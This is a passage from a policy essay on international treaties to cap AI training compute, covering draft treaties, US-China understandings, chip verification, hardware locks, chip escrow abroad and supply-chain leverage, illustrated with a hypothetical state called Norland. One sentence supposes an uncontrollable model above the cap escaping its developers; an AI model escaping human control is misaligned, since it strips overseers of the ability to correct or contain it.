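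President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union replied with a proposal that reversed the sequence. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the details of control would follow. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviets open their mines and factories to foreigners while America kept its bombs, and America could have stopped halfway, having learned where those sites were. The Soviet plan would have required America to give up its bombs with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building them.

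The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took effect. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort after Hiroshima to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

### Do the draft AI treaties cover armies?

Draft treaties on advanced AI have mostly avoided the exemption in today's AI laws. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was one of the first. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has written two versions of a stricter ban. *A Tentative Draft of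 a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, and the other version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Draft | Does it cover the parties' own armies? | Who would check? |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Yes, it bans "civilian or military" systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Independent evaluators, on terms to be negotiated later |
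| Existential Risk Observatory | "Ideally" | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Yes, each party promises not to conduct such runs itself | A new agency under a council of 15 states |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Yes, the parties themselves may not develop superintelligence, and a run above the limits counts as an attempt | A technical body under the United States and China |

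Miotti's treaty resembles the Biological Weapons Convention. Its bans cover the right things and apply to everyone, but states would report their own hardware and would promise only to negotiate "in good faith" about admitting evaluators. Members would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any response.

A related proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would have let one multinational laboratory work above the cap. Miotti's treaty text does not exempt such a laboratory, but it provides for an agency that would study very powerful systems and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely.

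The case against exempting an international laboratory from the cap starts with the reason for the cap, which applies to that laboratory too. If nobody knows how to control a model above the limit, an international team doesn't either, and an escaped model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. If models somewhat above the limit turn out to be safe, every government will want one for its own vital projects. A ban that covers everyone is also easier to defend at home than one that exempts a single laboratory.

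Supporters could answer that someone has to find out when the cap can safely be lifted, and that a shared laboratory would give members something to lose by leaving. But it would also put the most powerful models in one place, where the host country could seize them by force. Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers proposed spreading nuclear plants across countries to avoid that risk. The exemption makes more sense for research on controlling existing models than for training stronger ones.

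The MIRI drafts go much further on inspection. States would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites with permanent monitoring, so Norland's army would have inspectors beside its 20,000 chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also provides for challenge inspections, in which a state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site if a majority of the council agreed. The state would face at most 20 such visits a year and could object to particular inspectors. These limits are an attempt at Coe and Vaynman's compromise.

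The other version gives the United States and China more control. They would be the council's only initial members, and the council could act only by consensus. Because the council also approves challenge inspections, on that wording either country could block an inspection of its own secret site. This is worse than the EU's arrangement in 2003, when France and Germany could not vote on their own cases. Permanent monitoring of declared clusters would not need a new vote, but a government planning a breach would use a cluster it had never declared. Each side would have to rely mostly on its own satellites and spies to find one.

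The same rule weakens the promise to keep enforcing. If algorithms improved suddenly, the head of the technical body could lower the cap at once, but only for thirty days. After that, either Washington or Beijing could let the old cap return. A two-member council may still be realistic, since neither country is likely to accept being outvoted by 14 others on a matter of survival.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before withdrawing. If that state later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. This threat might well deter a small country, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China, because attacking either would risk nuclear war. MIRI's researchers accept that a state inside the agreement might run a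 covert project, and that leaders who feared such a project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

The Existential Risk Observatory's "ideally" is probably a fair description of what negotiators could get at first. If an agreement didn't cover armies, rivals would have as little to rely on as they do under today's AI laws.

### Trading chips for a slowdown

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the problem that sank the Baruch Plan. If the United States and China slow down together, the one in front stays in front. They expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress in AI, and to offer to drop the threat in return for a deal that limits the pace of both countries. The paper proposes a bargaining strategy rather than a treaty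 text, so whether a deal bound either army would depend on its terms.

The threat improves on Baruch's offer because it changes what China gets by refusing. If China expects to fall further behind, it has more reason to accept a slower race. But Washington would have to convince Beijing both that it would throttle China if the talks failed and that it would stop if they succeeded.

Four years of changing chip controls make both hard to believe. China has also begun to protect itself. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China wanted to build up its own suppliers. He thought those suppliers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right about how far behind they are, the threat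 will remain effective for some years. After that, the United States would have much less to bargain with.

Throttling could also backfire if China saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. In Powell's model, a country that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight early. China would have to find the offer of a deal as believable as the threat.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

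By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on some ways to talk and on one principle about weapons, but they had not agreed to limit compute, training runs or the pace of AI development.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments promised a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a memorandum on military communication in a crisis. Wu reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China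 AI cooperation and competition*, news report, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers armies but not companies, the reverse of the EU's AI Act. But it restricts only how an army uses its models, so Norland's army could train its forbidden model without breaking such a rule. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

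Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether humans control the decision to launch, because a missile looks the same whether an officer weighed the decision for an hour or pressed a button as soon as the software recommended it. Downs and colleagues would also ask what either side gave up. Generals rarely want a machine to start a war without their approval, so both armies could probably have accepted the principle of human control without changing their plans.

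The warning channel is modest but may be more useful. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. A channel cannot stop a forbidden training run, but it could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The officials who use it would also get to know each other, which would help if their governments wanted to negotiate a limit.

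The new American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle their tariff truce.

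## Can chips and supply chains take the decision out of a government's hands?

Washington and Beijing would not have to trust each other to keep to a compute limit if foreigners could see what each army's chips were doing, or if the chips stopped working without foreign permission. Engineers have built parts of such systems, mostly for other purposes. The hard part is making them work when the government that owns the chips and guards the buildings that house them wants to cheat.

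### What would foreign inspectors measure?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that a state's declared computing follows the rules and checking that the state has no large undeclared stock of chips. They describe six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle expose a breach without the others: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Koopmanschap and Barten collect further methods from eight proposals, including on-site inspections and tracking new chips from the factory.

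| Method | What it measures | Who checks | How ready it is | If the host government is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A signed log of what each chip ran | Foreign experts | Parts exist, but it needs years of work | Works only if both sides trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices both sides have examined | Needs development | Works if nobody can tamper with the devices |
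| Power meters and other sensors | Whether electricity use fits the declared work | Devices both sides have examined | Needs development | Works if nobody can tamper with the devices |
| On-site inspection | How many chips there are, and whether any have left | Foreign inspectors | Ready | Works until the government shuts the door |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What the staff know | Inspectors or a foreign agency | Ready | Depends on how safely staff can talk |
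| Spying and satellites | Buildings, heat, purchases, messages | Rival states | Ready | Needs no consent, but can miss small sites |
| Tracking from the factory | Where each new chip goes | Chipmakers and inspectors | Nearly ready | Works if the suspect does not control the factory |

Inspectors could combine the technical methods to check whether declared jobs account for all the computing a cluster could have done. Norland's army has 20,000 H100s, which can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their top speed. Suppose the army declares jobs that add up to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors confirm them by rerunning random samples on a small cluster that both sides guard. That leaves 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for, too little for a run above the cap of 10²⁵. But if the chips could reach 50% of their top speed, the unaccounted part would be 2.2 × 10²⁵, more than twice the cap.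 Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a cluster can reach among the open problems.

Recognising a training run from the outside would be simpler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested the software on operators trying to disguise their work.

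Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state. They think physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could restrict the cabling so that groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The state's army could still use finished models, because these mostly send out text, but it would struggle to train a model across many groups. One group would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. This restriction may not work for long, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

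These checks apply only to chips the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites can detect a site with 10,000 H100s because its cooling plant looks too large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Yet about 3,250 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so Norland's cap is already too low to enforce by satellite alone. Aircraft would see more detail, but Norland could close its airspace.

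Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings. Few factories make the chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of sales records.

A chip's location can also be checked after its sale, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips. These checks would help the US government keep enforcing its export controls but would not reveal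 what an army did with chips at a known address.

The methods most useful for a treaty are also the least mature, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If the leading firms started today, the chips would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest. Any agreement before then would depend mainly on inspectors, whom a government can turn away.

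### Chips that need permission to run

Inspectors can expose a breach but can't prevent one. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a stronger measure: building the restriction into the hardware. He expects governments to exempt their own armies, and companies close to them, from any safety law they pass.

Manufacturers would add a small trusted chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would each issue a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The hardware would run for another week only if it received all three signatures.

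The same three signatures would work on every machine, so the bodies could not keep Norland's army running while they stopped everybody else. If AI seemed about to cause a catastrophe, they could withhold the signatures and cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99%. Buterin would use such a pause to gain a year or two to prepare.

The all-or-nothing rule removes much of the reward for cheating. A forbidden training run is most valuable when rivals have stopped, but any signatures that restarted Norland's chips would also restart its rivals' chips.

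However, this mechanism can pause computing but cannot cap it. As long as the signatures keep arriving, Norland's army can train a model of any size. To enforce a cap, the chips would have to count operations, or the three bodies would have to license each data centre separately. Separate licences would make exemptions possible again.

Suppose the three bodies did issue separate licences. In a given year, each has a 10% chance of coming under Norland's control and signing a licence it should refuse. Each also has a 10% chance of refusing a licence it should sign, because of a mistake or a political quarrel. If these failures are independent, the risks are:

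| Signatures required | Norland's army gets an improper exemption | A lawful data centre has to shut down |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring every signature almost rules out an improper exemption, but few hospitals or banks would rely on a data centre with a one-in-four chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. The low figures also assume that the three bodies decide independently. If one alliance controlled all three, Norland might need to win over only that alliance, and the chance of an improper exemption could rise from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

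The length of the licence matters too. Norland's cluster needs about 15 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a weekly licence would expire in time to stop a forbidden run, while a three-month licence would not.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no one has built a prototype of a chip that needs several parties' approval. Simpler licences are closer to existing products. Under one proposal, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed, and at that speed Norland's cluster would need four years to reach the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing such licences now, alongside more ambitious designs.

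### A guard inside the box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of those designs. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", and all data would pass through it. The processor could prove to a foreign government that training a model had used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing anything else about the model. If anybody opened the enclosure, the system would erase the secret keys that made its reports believable, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

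States would still have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Different parties could also make the processor and the enclosure. Cryptography wired into a chip is also hard to replace if mathematicians later find a way to break it.

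The guarantee processor could either report what the chip did or stop the chip from exceeding a limit. If it enforced a limit, a group of states would hold the keys needed to change the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest easing the trade-off in the table by requiring every key-holding state to approve a change to the rules, but letting a majority extend existing rules that are about to expire. With the same illustrative numbers, Norland would have a 0.1% chance of loosening the cap, and the risk of a wrongful shutdown would be 2.8%.

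The drawback is that any key-holder could block a lower cap when better algorithms made one necessary. And if there were only three key-holders, two could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the third made concessions.

Locks might even make an agreement less stable than inspections would. In a model by Aarne and Petrie, two rival states value keeping their agreement at 1. If either breaks it, they race. Winning is worth w, while losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which has probability c. If the state that breaks the agreement first would win with probability q, provided there was no catastrophe, it does better by keeping the agreement when

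w × (1 − c) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (w = 1.5) and c is 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, q has to be below 56%, so even a small head start could tempt a government to cheat.

Under an agreement based on inspections, rivals that caught Norland cheating could drop their own limits at once, which would keep q close to 50%. But if Norland secretly bypassed the locks, its rivals would still have locked chips when they discovered the breach, and q could be much higher. Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspections would probably be more stable, unless only a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage.

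The result depends heavily on w. Leaders who thought winning was worth ten times as much as the agreement would keep it only if they put the risk of catastrophe above 80%, even with no head start. For such leaders, a working lock would be more useful than inspections.

### Penalties that need no decision

Patell and Guest consider a related device, automatic degradation, as a way for the United States to promise not to attack first with powerful AI. If sensors detected an American first strike, they would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. But an enemy might fake evidence of a strike to disarm the United States.

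A compute cap could use a simpler trigger, with Norland's chips locking whenever the inspectors' weekly confirmation failed to arrive. Expelling the inspectors would then lock the army's chips, and nobody would have to prove that a forbidden run had happened. But the inspectors' own governments could also lock the chips by calling the inspectors home, so Norland would want confirmations from several countries.

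The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partly automatic penalty. If any participant complained to the UN Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto couldn't protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them. Sanctions work only if governments apply them, a form of cooperation that a lock inside a chip would not need.

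### Who could cut off whom?

The countries that supply advanced chips could also punish a breach by refusing to sell more. Even the United States relies on foreign suppliers. Nvidia designs its chips in California but depends on TSMC's factories, mostly in Taiwan, which depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins the processors to their memory, and two of the three makers of that memory are South Korean.

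The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore, in principle, stop America's supply of new AI chips, but they have little reason to punish the United States. Taiwan needs American weapons to deter China, and the Dutch company ASML builds key parts of its light sources in San Diego.

A small country that uses its chip industry against a great power also risks retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

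China is more exposed. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell it an EUV machine, so Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and spoils more of the chips. They also struggle to get enough high-bandwidth memory. But the United States and its allies control these chokepoints, so Washington can use them to put pressure on Beijing, and nobody has comparable leverage over Washington.

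Both countries are trying to become less dependent. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer there for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

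If they are right, China could begin to escape its main chokepoint before chips that securely count their own operations become widespread. A prototype is a long way from mass production, so others would probably keep some leverage over China after 2030. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period when a few suppliers could build controls into every advanced chip may end before engineers finish developing those controls.

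Aarne and Petrie mention the possibility of deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make the chips alone, but governments are currently paying companies to do the opposite.

Foreign-controlled locks on chips give governments another reason to look for other suppliers. In July 2025, after American politicians had proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. Nvidia said they did not, and argued publicly against putting kill switches in chips. The Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic's models. An army that knew, rather than only suspected, that foreigners could stop its chips would have a much stronger reason to switch suppliers.

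### Keeping chips in other countries

A government could also place some of its data centres abroad. Patell and Guest discuss this as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Money works badly for this because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then break its promise. But chips could stay abroad indefinitely while their owner used them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

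Suppose Norland's army keeps 4,000 of its H100s at home and puts 4,000 in each of four other countries. If all four hosts cut the power when Norland starts a forbidden run, the army needs 73 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 15. This arrangement is a weaker version of the 1946 plan to spread nuclear plants around the world, because it gives rivals more warning but does not guarantee that they can catch up.

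The hosts would have to be willing to switch off Norland's chips. An ally might leave them running, while a rival might be too eager to hold on to such valuable hardware. Norland would also need to stop adding chips at home, so inspectors would still have to track new ones. An army would want the chips it most needed in a war to be somewhere no foreigner could switch them off.

Patell and Guest doubt that losing a deposit, or any other penalty, would outweigh the gains from overwhelming power. Chips might keep their value better than money, since a country that had grown rich through AI would still need them to run its models. The country might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack both the countries hosting them and its main adversary at the same time, before the hosts could destroy the chips.

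### Is delay enough?

A determined government can probably escape any of these controls eventually. It physically controls the chips within its borders and can give skilled engineers years to study them. It can seize any offices or staff that an authorising body has on its territory. It can also make its own chips without locks. The H100s that armies and companies already own have no locks, although Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

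Falling compute needs will weaken every design. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, a forbidden model that takes 3,250 chips to train in 90 days today will take about 360 in two years. Buterin calls his proposal a stopgap because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what now takes a supercomputer.

Defenders of hardware controls reply that they do not have to be unbreakable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares them with nuclear inspections, which are meant to reveal when a state diverts uranium but cannot physically stop it. By this standard, a seal on a chip is good enough if nobody can break it unnoticed. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state with its own factories could leave an agreement by making ordinary chips again, but they expect this to take long enough for others to react.

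Whether a warning is long enough depends on what rivals can do in that time. If inspectors report a broken seal within a week, Norland's army still needs about eight days to reach the cap with all its chips at home, or 66 days with most of them abroad. Eight days is barely enough time to hold an emergency summit. In 66 days, rivals could threaten sanctions, cut off supplies and, if they already had the chips, start their own training runs. Rivals that had to build a data centre first would need about four months.

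Rivals would therefore want to keep large clusters of their own, ready to use if Norland cheated. But those clusters would also let the rivals cheat, and Norland would want just as much warning if they did.
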